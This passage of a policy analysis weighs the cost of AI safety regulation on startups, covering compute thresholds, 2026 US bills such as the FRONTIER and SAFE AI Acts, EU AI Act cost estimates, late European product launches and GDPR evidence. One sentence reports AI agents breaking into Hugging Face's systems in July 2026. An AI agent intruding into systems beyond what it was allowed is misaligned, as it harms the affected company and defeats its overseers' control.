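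But raising the compute threshold to spare small firms as computing gets cheaper would make it easier for efficient models to escape testing, and catching those models would require lowering it. Together, cheaper computing and more efficient models cut the cost of matching a given model by a factor of about 3.7 a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $38 million next year and under $3 million in three years, less than the $5 million test.

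A compute threshold can protect startups and still cover dangerous models only while those models are expensive to train. Once small firms can afford to train them, lawmakers will have to choose between exempting some dangerous models and making small firms pay for testing. They could ease this tradeoff by funding tests of small developers' models, or by starting with a cheap screening test and requiring the full set of tests only for models that score worryingly well.

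### Capability, spending or size

A rule based on capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about, because it would exempt a huge model that is harmless and cover a small one that is dangerous. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested, so a startup can't know in advance whether it will be covered. This problem is severe under Trump's order, because the benchmark of hacking ability that determines coverage is classified.

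A threshold can also be set relative to the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Kumar and Manning found that a moving compute threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which is a manageable number for a testing agency. But as larger models are built, a moving threshold stops covering older ones that are still just as dangerous.

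Thresholds based on revenue or spending track a company's ability to pay, so they help startups most, but they are weak indicators of risk. A revenue threshold in particular misses well-funded laboratories that don't sell anything yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that under the Great American AI Act draft, such a company could have trained frontier models "while owing nothing".

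The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and how much they owe depends on their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
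| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The loophole that the blog's author considers fixed is closed for the reports but still open for the heavier duties, because a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

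Startups benefit from this arrangement. A company in the large tier has spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI development, so even $5 million a year for audits and paperwork would be at most 1.5% of that spending.

The bill could cause problems for firms that build on open-weight models because it adds the compute of the original training run to whatever the next developer uses for fine-tuning. Read literally, it might treat a startup that spent $50,000 adapting an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP as a frontier developer, although it is unclear whether fine-tuning alone counts as having "trained" the model. The startup would have to file only the lowest tier's reports, but those could still be a nuisance to a company of ten people. SB 1047 handled this better by ignoring small amounts of fine-tuning.

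### Would firms stay below the line on purpose?

Any threshold gives firms just below it a reason not to grow. The best evidence on whether this harms innovation comes from France, where many labor rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm has to set up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme, for example, and large layoffs become more complicated.

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, linked administrative records on French firms to their patents. Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the economists found a sharp dip just below 50 employees. To check that the rules that start at 50 employees were responsible, they looked at how firms responded when demand in their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Firms usually innovated more, but those just under the threshold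 responded much less, presumably because growing would have pushed them over it.

The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns and estimated that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by about 5.4%. Roughly four-fifths of the loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest from effects such as fewer new firms. Unlike the dip in the data, the 5.4% estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

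The losses were confined to incremental innovation. A firm with a minor improvement might grow from 48 employees to 52, and the rules that take effect at 50 could cancel out the gain. A firm with a breakthrough expects to grow far past 50, so the threshold hardly affects its decision to innovate.

AI developers at the frontier resemble the second kind of firm. The largest training runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid a $5 million test would soon be a generation behind its competitors. No company trying to compete at the frontier would do that. A company that wants to offer a cheap, good-enough model might, because a 10% smaller training run would barely reduce the model's performance. The loss to innovation would then be tiny too. Companies can adjust compute more easily than headcount, so avoidance is more likely but each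 case does less harm.

Revenue thresholds should cause even less trouble. Suppose crossing California's $500 million line costs a company $5 million a year, and the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It would break even at $525 million, so only a company that expected to stay between those two figures would have a reason to keep its sales below the line. A company could also try to split itself in two, but the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

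Avoidance would show up as a cluster of models just under a threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the compute at the EU threshold, and DeepSeek trained it in 2024, before the EU's duties for such models applied. A shortage of advanced chips explains its size better than avoidance does. The French study covered thousands of firms near its threshold, but only a few dozen companies are likely to come close to 10^26 FLOP in the next few years, so a similar effect in AI would be hard to measure even if it existed.

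The size of the burden matters too. The French rules apply permanently to everything a firm does, including hiring and firing, whereas a testing mandate applies to particular models. But a long hold could still encourage companies to stay under the threshold, because a company that expected to lose three months of sales by crossing it would have a much stronger reason to avoid doing so than one that expected a $5 million bill.

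### Who the federal proposals of 2026 would cover

Congress hasn't passed any of the proposals, most of which target the same few companies. The broadest early attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would have subjected the largest developers to audits and blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

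In July the same two sponsors turned its section on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which sets duties by the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the Act covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier at roughly five developers. The lowest tier is wider because it has no financial test, and it will grow as more developers pass 10^26 FLOP.

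The Senate bill under discussion in September would instead have applied to models with the most advanced capabilities. Among American companies, Stan reports, this meant Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the bill would have let the commerce secretary block a release or demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

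In September, OpenAI called on Congress to move faster and adopt mandatory national rules based on capability, including alignment tests that a model would have to pass before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, notes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. A capability test would suit OpenAI fairly well because it would cover efficient competitors, including small ones, that a compute threshold would miss. It therefore offers startups less certainty than the 10^26 threshold does.

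Sacks thought Anthropic's draft bill covered too many companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought it required too little of the companies it covered, and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. A bill can have both faults, since its threshold and the duties it imposes are separate choices. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

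By early December there were three serious bills, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version, which has no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a developer could release an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing.
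- The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release.

The SAFE AI Act therefore reaches models that never go on sale, so a hold under it could slow a developer's own research. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. On Epoch AI's estimate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by almost a factor of five in that time.

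None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states can build on. A state could therefore set a lower threshold than the federal one, and a startup that Congress had exempted could still face a testing requirement in California.

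Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. The White House's SI Force has set an earlier deadline of December 31 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

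## The EU AI Act: cost estimates and delayed releases

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress spent much of 2026 debating. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous capabilities, but developers don't need approval to release them. The direct costs of these rules should therefore come more from tests and paperwork than from delay. The most widely quoted estimate of the Act's cost, €31 billion over five years, covers a different part of the law.

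### Tests without a permit

The strictest model rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which usually means models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross that threshold. They must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the risks they find, and protect the model from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among those risks.

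Developers of less powerful general-purpose models mainly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models under a free license are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but those that pose systemic risk must still meet the safety requirements.

The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting the safety duties. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, tests each new model against that framework, and gives the Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. Outside evaluators have to take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before launch, and a company acting in good faith can send a short version first and the full one up to 15 business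 days later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

After release, developers must report serious incidents. The Code's deadlines run from two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

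The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, about 50 times what SB 1047 would have allowed for a repeat violation involving a $100 million model. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). European customers could lose a model they were already using, as Fable 5's customers did.

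Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Developers have no general duty to wait for the result. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit that small could delay releases under a licensing system, but under the AI Act a shortage of staff mostly means weaker enforcement.

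The Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems somewhat like medical devices. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Before selling one, the developer has to set up a quality management system, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the AI system meets the Act's requirements. ITIF (2021) noted that the developer would have to update the assessment after any substantial change. Most developers can do the assessment themselves, but an independent body has to assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices.

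A frontier developer can release a general-purpose model without a conformity assessment, but a startup that builds a hiring tool on that model will need one before it can sell the tool.

### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Start date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
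| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | December 2026 | In force since December 2 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

Regnier called the Act "fully enforced", which is accurate for its rules on AI models but not for those on high-risk systems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

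The postponements come from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the amendment to July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. One reason for it was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing since updated. Without the other standards, companies had no agreed way to prove that they met the requirements they were preparing for.

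*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment allowed more time but left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Frontier developers also lack formal standards. The Commission hasn't requested any for general-purpose models, and signing the Code doesn't give developers the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

### Where the €31 billion came from

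The dispute over costs began with a study that the Commission paid for before proposing the Act in April 2021. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, assumed an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated that the compliance tasks, from checking data to filling in forms, would take about 343 hours in total, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for extra data brought the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

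The study estimated the cost for all of Europe by dividing forecast AI spending by €170,000 to get a number of systems, then multiplying that number by €29,277. This is the same as taking 17% of all AI spending. The study then reduced the result twice, first because only about 10% of systems were expected to be high-risk, and again because many firms already did some of the required work.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much larger estimate that July in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help fund. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the estimate "flawed" and that the Center stood by it.

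The study's authors replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They thought that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI spending and left out both reductions. Adding up the yearly figures in their study supports this explanation:

| Assumptions | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI covered, no existing compliance | €31.3 billion |
| All AI covered, existing compliance counted | €24.2 billion |
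| 10% covered, no existing compliance | €3.1 billion |
| 10% covered, existing compliance counted | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with a lower forecast of AI spending | €1.0 billion |

The share of AI that counts as high-risk accounts for most of the difference. Reducing that share from 100% to 10% cuts the cost by 90%, while accounting for existing compliance cuts it by less than a quarter. Mueller agreed that the debate depended on this share, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). He had classed more than a third of the economy, by value, as high-risk. CEPS answered that the law covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides admissions, but not software that plans timetables. Even if 35% of AI spending were high-risk, the cost in the first row of the table would fall to about €11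 billion.

The 10% figure is also an assumption, and the Commission expected anything from 5% to 15%. When appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, classified 106 business systems under the draft law in 2023, it found that 18% were high-risk and another 40% were unclear. After accounting for existing compliance, a high-risk share of 18% would cost about €4.4 billion. If every unclear system also turned out to be high-risk, the cost would be about €14 billion, so the law's vague definition of high-risk could add almost €10 billion.

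Mueller's warning about small firms holds up better. He wrote that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. CEPS suspected that he had added the study's highest figure for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to a year's maintenance at €71,400. The business would pay for setup only once, so in later years it would pay about 7% of its profits. Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems. Startups usually don't, however, and Renda and colleagues conceded that the upfront cost could keep newcomers out of the market. They also left out the cost of consultants and outside legal advice, which small firms are more likely to need.

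Both forecasts covered 2021 to 2025, but the high-risk duties still haven't started, so their mandatory cost over that period was zero. Companies did spend money preparing, and some investors may have waited for clearer rules, but neither estimate included these effects.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still cites both the 17% and the €400,000 figures. The €31 billion figure was in a headline again in March 2026, when The Parliament Magazine published *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* by the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE. The article puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues give the same number as their upper estimate of the global cost in 2025, but their figure for the EU is €726 million. If DIGITALEUROPE took its number from that estimate, it overstated the European cost more than fourfold.

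### Costs for frontier developers and startups

None of these estimates covers frontier models specifically, because the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one later. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) found that the cost of compliance was small relative to the total investment needed to build such a model. The nonprofit supported regulating these models and based its analysis on a draft article that lawmakers later replaced.

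The conclusion is plausible for large companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already doing much of the testing before the Act applied. Small developers just over the EU threshold would find the same tests much harder to afford. The Code allows them simpler methods, which should help, but how much depends on which of these the AI Office accepts.

In late 2022, appliedAI and national AI associations, whose members would bear the costs, surveyed 113 European AI startups. Half expected the Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. A third thought their own systems would be high-risk, more than three times the share in the Commission's study. These answers show that founders were worried, but they are poor predictors of what the founders would do, because the final text didn't exist yet and a company that dislikes a proposed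 law has a reason to say it might leave.

Established companies had similar complaints. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. But Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month, so it apparently found the rules for frontier models tolerable.

### Products that reached Europe late

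Several well-known AI products became available in Europe months later than in the United States, and a few model licenses excluded European companies. The table lists the law that the company or regulator blamed in each case.

| Product | What happened | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Offline for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy law |
| Google's Bard | Almost four months behind the US and Britain, until July 2023 | Privacy law |
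| Claude app | Ten months behind the US and Britain, until May 2024 | None named |
| Meta AI assistant | About 18 months behind the US, until March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that handle images | License excluded companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Five months behind the US, until March 2025 | Competition law |
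| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Almost 12 weeks late, until February 2025 | None named |

Privacy regulators caused the clearest delays. Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT after changing its privacy notices and controls. Google postponed Bard after the Irish regulator complained that it hadn't received enough information about privacy. Meta held back its assistant when the same regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms work with rivals' products, and said that opening up its system could endanger users' privacy and security. Apple was fighting the Commission over that law at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the law's harms.

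All of these events took place before August 2025, when the AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models began. The Act therefore can't have required any of the delays, although companies may have been cautious because they knew it was coming. Sora reached Britain and the EU on the same day, even though Britain has no AI Act. Britain does have a privacy law very close to the EU's, but Bard was available there from the start, so the way regulators apply a law may matter as much as its text.

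These delays did hurt Europeans. A company in Munich couldn't build on Meta's newest image models while a competitor in Boston could. But it would be wrong to attribute every late launch to AI testing, since other laws caused delays. The effect of the AI Act since August 2025 is harder to see, partly because the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which model versions were available in the EU, Cornelißen reports. The best-documented European loss of access in 2026, to Anthropic's Mythos, resulted from an American order.

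### Why Europe trails at the frontier

Europe was behind in developing AI models well before the AI Act. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission in 2024 that American developers had built about 70% of the foundation models released since 2017. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The Act can't explain that gap, because its duties for AI models began only in August 2025.

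Funding explains much more of it. Draghi found that EU companies received about 6% of the world's funding for AI startups and American companies 61%. Mistral's €1.7 billion round in September 2025 was very large by European standards, but OpenAI had raised $40 billion in one round that spring. Testing a model would cost an estimated $5 million, about a quarter of a percent of what Mistral raised, so removing that cost would do almost nothing to close the funding gap.

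Energy is probably a larger cost than testing too. Draghi reported that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, which is 98 million kilowatt-hours if each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At an assumed American price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $8 million. European prices would add $8 million to $16 million. But a European developer can avoid this by renting computers elsewhere, so expensive power affects where companies build data centers more than where they hire researchers.

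Europe has plenty of researchers, but American companies can pay them more and buy whole laboratories. Google, for example, bought London's DeepMind in 2014 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

The EU's market is large but divided by language, national law and local business habits. A common AI law could help by replacing 27 different ones, if countries apply it in the same way. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission which office would be the main contact for enforcement.

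Hoffmann and Nurski (2021), in *What is holding back artificial intelligence adoption in Europe?*, list regulation among the obstacles to using AI, along with shortages of skilled workers, finance and data. Meyers (2024), in *Implementing the AI Act*, describes how reports by Draghi and the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta put pressure on the Commission to simplify its rules. Founders face all of these rules at once, and the combined burden may discourage investment even if the AI Act adds little to it. That is a good reason to cut overlapping requirements, but it doesn't show that testing frontier models is what holds Europe back.

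The diffusion claim also has little support so far. About 7% of European businesses outside finance used AI when Mueller wrote in 2021. By 2025, the EU's statistics office put the share at 20% of businesses with at least ten employees. Adoption might have grown faster without the prospect of high-risk rules, and the claim can't be properly tested until those rules start in December 2027.

### Britain's worry about driving developers away

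Britain offers a partial comparison, because it left the EU in 2020 and chose lighter AI rules. Its governments called their approach "pro-innovation" and asked existing regulators to regulate how AI is used instead of the models themselves. Ritchie and colleagues write that a new government promised binding requirements for the most powerful models in 2024 but hadn't introduced them by mid-2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

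In the evidence behind its AI policy, the UK government had already modeled how many firms would leave the market, or never enter it, under different rules. It also modeled how rules could have the opposite effect by raising consumers' trust and making them more willing to share data.

Britain has lighter AI rules than the EU but no independent frontier developer. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment there at $4.5 billion in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States. Avoiding an AI Act wasn't enough to close the gap, though Britain might have done worse with one.

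The EU's experience gives little support to the fear that regulation will drive AI companies away. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened offices in several EU cities. Locating elsewhere would not have exempted them, because the Act covers any general-purpose model offered in the EU. Google DeepMind likewise gains little from being based in London, outside the EU, because Google sells its models in the EU.

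A British law would have less leverage than the EU's because the British market is much smaller, so a developer could more easily skip it. A law that applied only to laboratories in Britain would give them a reason to move. Britain could reduce both risks by accepting the tests that developers already run for the EU, since developers would then incur most of the testing cost even without a British law.

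## The GDPR: measured effects of compliance costs on small firms

Estimates of the AI Act's cost are still mostly forecasts, but economists have measured how an earlier European law affected digital businesses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on May 25, 2018. It doesn't require testing or a waiting period before release, so its effects can't be used to estimate the cost of delay. But they provide the best evidence on whether compliance costs favor large companies over small ones.

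The GDPR covers organizations based in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there, more than 20 million firms in all. They need a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. They must also protect the data, keep records of how they use it, report breaches, and correct or delete data on request. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

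The GDPR is easier to study than most regulations for two reasons. It passed in April 2016 but took effect across the EU on a single day two years later, so researchers can compare the months before and after. It also exempts American firms that serve only Americans, which provides a comparison group. Researchers subtract the change in the United States from the change in Europe over the same period and attribute the difference to the law. This works only if both would otherwise have followed the same trend. It works poorly for apps and websites because many companies changed their products for everyone, so studies of those markets rely mainly on comparing outcomes before and after the law took effect.

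### How a rule for everyone can favor large firms

Some of the GDPR's costs, such as answering customers' requests, grow with the amount of data a firm holds, while others, such as employing a data protection officer, are largely fixed. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, cite surveys that put the cost of compliance at between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest. On those figures, a hypothetical company with $50 million in revenue would spend 3.4% of it on compliance, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.14%. Other surveys give quite different averages, but the ratio between the two cost estimates would have to be off by a factor of more than 20 for both companies to spend the same share of revenue.

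*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) summarizes earlier theoretical work in which privacy rules impose costs on every firm but hurt small and new firms more, especially where the product is free. A firm funded by advertising can't recover its compliance costs by raising its price.

Large firms can also gain because their customers see them as the safer choice. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. These vendors often receive personal data, so each one adds to a website's legal risk under the GDPR. The economists visited more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

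The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a drop of about 15%. Roughly three-quarters of the drop came within a couple of days of the deadline. To see which vendors lost out, the economists measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal companies would score 1,000, and a monopoly 10,000. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, whereas it would have stayed the same if websites had dropped large and small vendors in equal proportion.

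The table shows the four largest vendor categories. The last column covers sites that used both the category's leading vendor and a competitor, then dropped one of the two.

| Type of vendor | Change in vendors per site after a week | Change in concentration | Sites that kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24% | +25% | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | −10% | +2% | 74.3% (Google) |
| Audience measurement | −11% | +6% | 93.5% (Google) |
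| Social media | −12% | +4% | 87.2% (Facebook) |

Google and Facebook account for the entire increase in concentration. When Johnson and colleagues left those two companies out, concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6%. Consent pop-ups don't seem to explain the increase, because concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without them. The websites themselves chose the biggest vendors, perhaps because those vendors had better products or seemed more likely to comply with the law.

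This is good evidence that a rule can help large firms even without a large fixed cost, but it doesn't show how much smaller vendors lost. The economists counted websites, not revenue, so a vendor that lost many small sites might have lost little money. The overall concentration index also remained very low. A market such as audience measurement is the larger concern. Its index started at 4,116, well above the 2,500 that American regulators then treated as highly concentrated, and rose 239 points in a week.

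### Investors and young companies

Startups are the main concern in the AI debate, and the best-known study of how the GDPR affected them looks at venture capital. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared deals in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, the monthly number of deals for EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for companies that relied more on data. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave a similar overall result.

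These declines are relative to American deals, so the calculation would also have shown a fall in Europe if European deals had stayed flat while American ones boomed. The pattern across companies makes that explanation less likely, because an American boom alone wouldn't obviously leave behind the young, data-heavy and consumer-facing companies most exposed to a privacy law.

The reaction also varied with the investor's location. Jia and colleagues found that, relative to the United States, deals fell by 22.2% when the investor was from outside the EU, 15.8% when the investor was from another EU country, and 12.1% when the investor was from the company's own country. A startup's compliance costs are the same whoever invests in it, so they can't easily explain these differences on their own. Uncertainty probably matters too. An investor in Berlin may have a fair idea of how strictly German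 regulators will apply a vague rule, while one in California has to pay someone to find out.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a stricter comparison in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* They compared how the gap between data-heavy and other industries changed in Europe and in the United States. A general boom in American venture capital would affect both kinds of industry and largely cancel out. They still found a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds with American investors but no EU ones in Europe's data-heavy industries. This covers only one kind of deal, and European investors may have replaced some of the money. But Europe relies on American investors because its own venture capital industry is small. Over the past decade, annual venture investment has averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy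 Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

### The missing apps

The most dramatic figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked the availability of 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store each quarter from 2016 to 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by almost a third by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 did in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

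Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. Together they accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so losing them did little harm in itself. The economists were more worried about the apps that developers never launched.

The effect of losing those apps depends on whether developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they can, higher costs will deter only the weak ideas and total usage will hardly fall, but if they can't, a rule that halves the number of new apps will also halve the number of hits. The evidence is close to the second case. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%, almost as much as the total number of new apps, and the share of all usage that went to new apps fell by 45.3%.

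From these patterns, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%, assuming developers cannot predict at all which apps will succeed. If developers have a little foresight, enough to explain why the number of successful apps fell slightly less than the total, the estimated loss is 17.5%. Both are model estimates for a distant future when every app dates from after the GDPR, not measurements of what users lost in 2018 or 2019.

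Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. The number in Apple's store, where old apps had always been cleared out, did not drop comparably, although the GDPR applied there too.

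Janßen and colleagues knew about some of Google's policies but thought they came too early or too late to explain the drop. Their other evidence doesn't settle whether the GDPR caused it. Apps that requested sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear in the quarter after the law took effect (29.7% against 15.6%), and those that disappeared had received fewer updates. The GDPR could explain both facts, but so could a purge of outdated apps and apps without privacy policies. Developers in the EU also weren't unusually likely to lose apps. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of their apps disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU.

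The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because new apps in Apple's store also fell, from roughly 200,000 a quarter to about half that by late 2018. A maturing app market could have contributed, and the fall began before the law took effect, though developers might have held back apps in anticipation of it. The economists also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers suggest that the law reduced the number of apps, but probably by less than the headline figures imply.

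### What it cost the firms that stayed

The GDPR was much less damaging to most established firms. Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than they would have if they had followed the American trend. The amount of data they stored may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk.

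The economists then calculated that data would have to become about 22% more expensive on average to make firms behave this way, with smaller increases for larger firms. But firms spend much more on computing than on storing data, and both are a small part of their total costs, so production costs rose by only 0.62% in software, 0.16% in other services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Across EU firms in the industries studied, that adds up to €18.1 billion a year.

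These percentages exclude fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, which burden small firms most. They also exclude multinational companies and any effect on innovation. The estimates show that a typical firm could afford to use data under the GDPR, but a startup might still have struggled to pay for setting up a compliance system.

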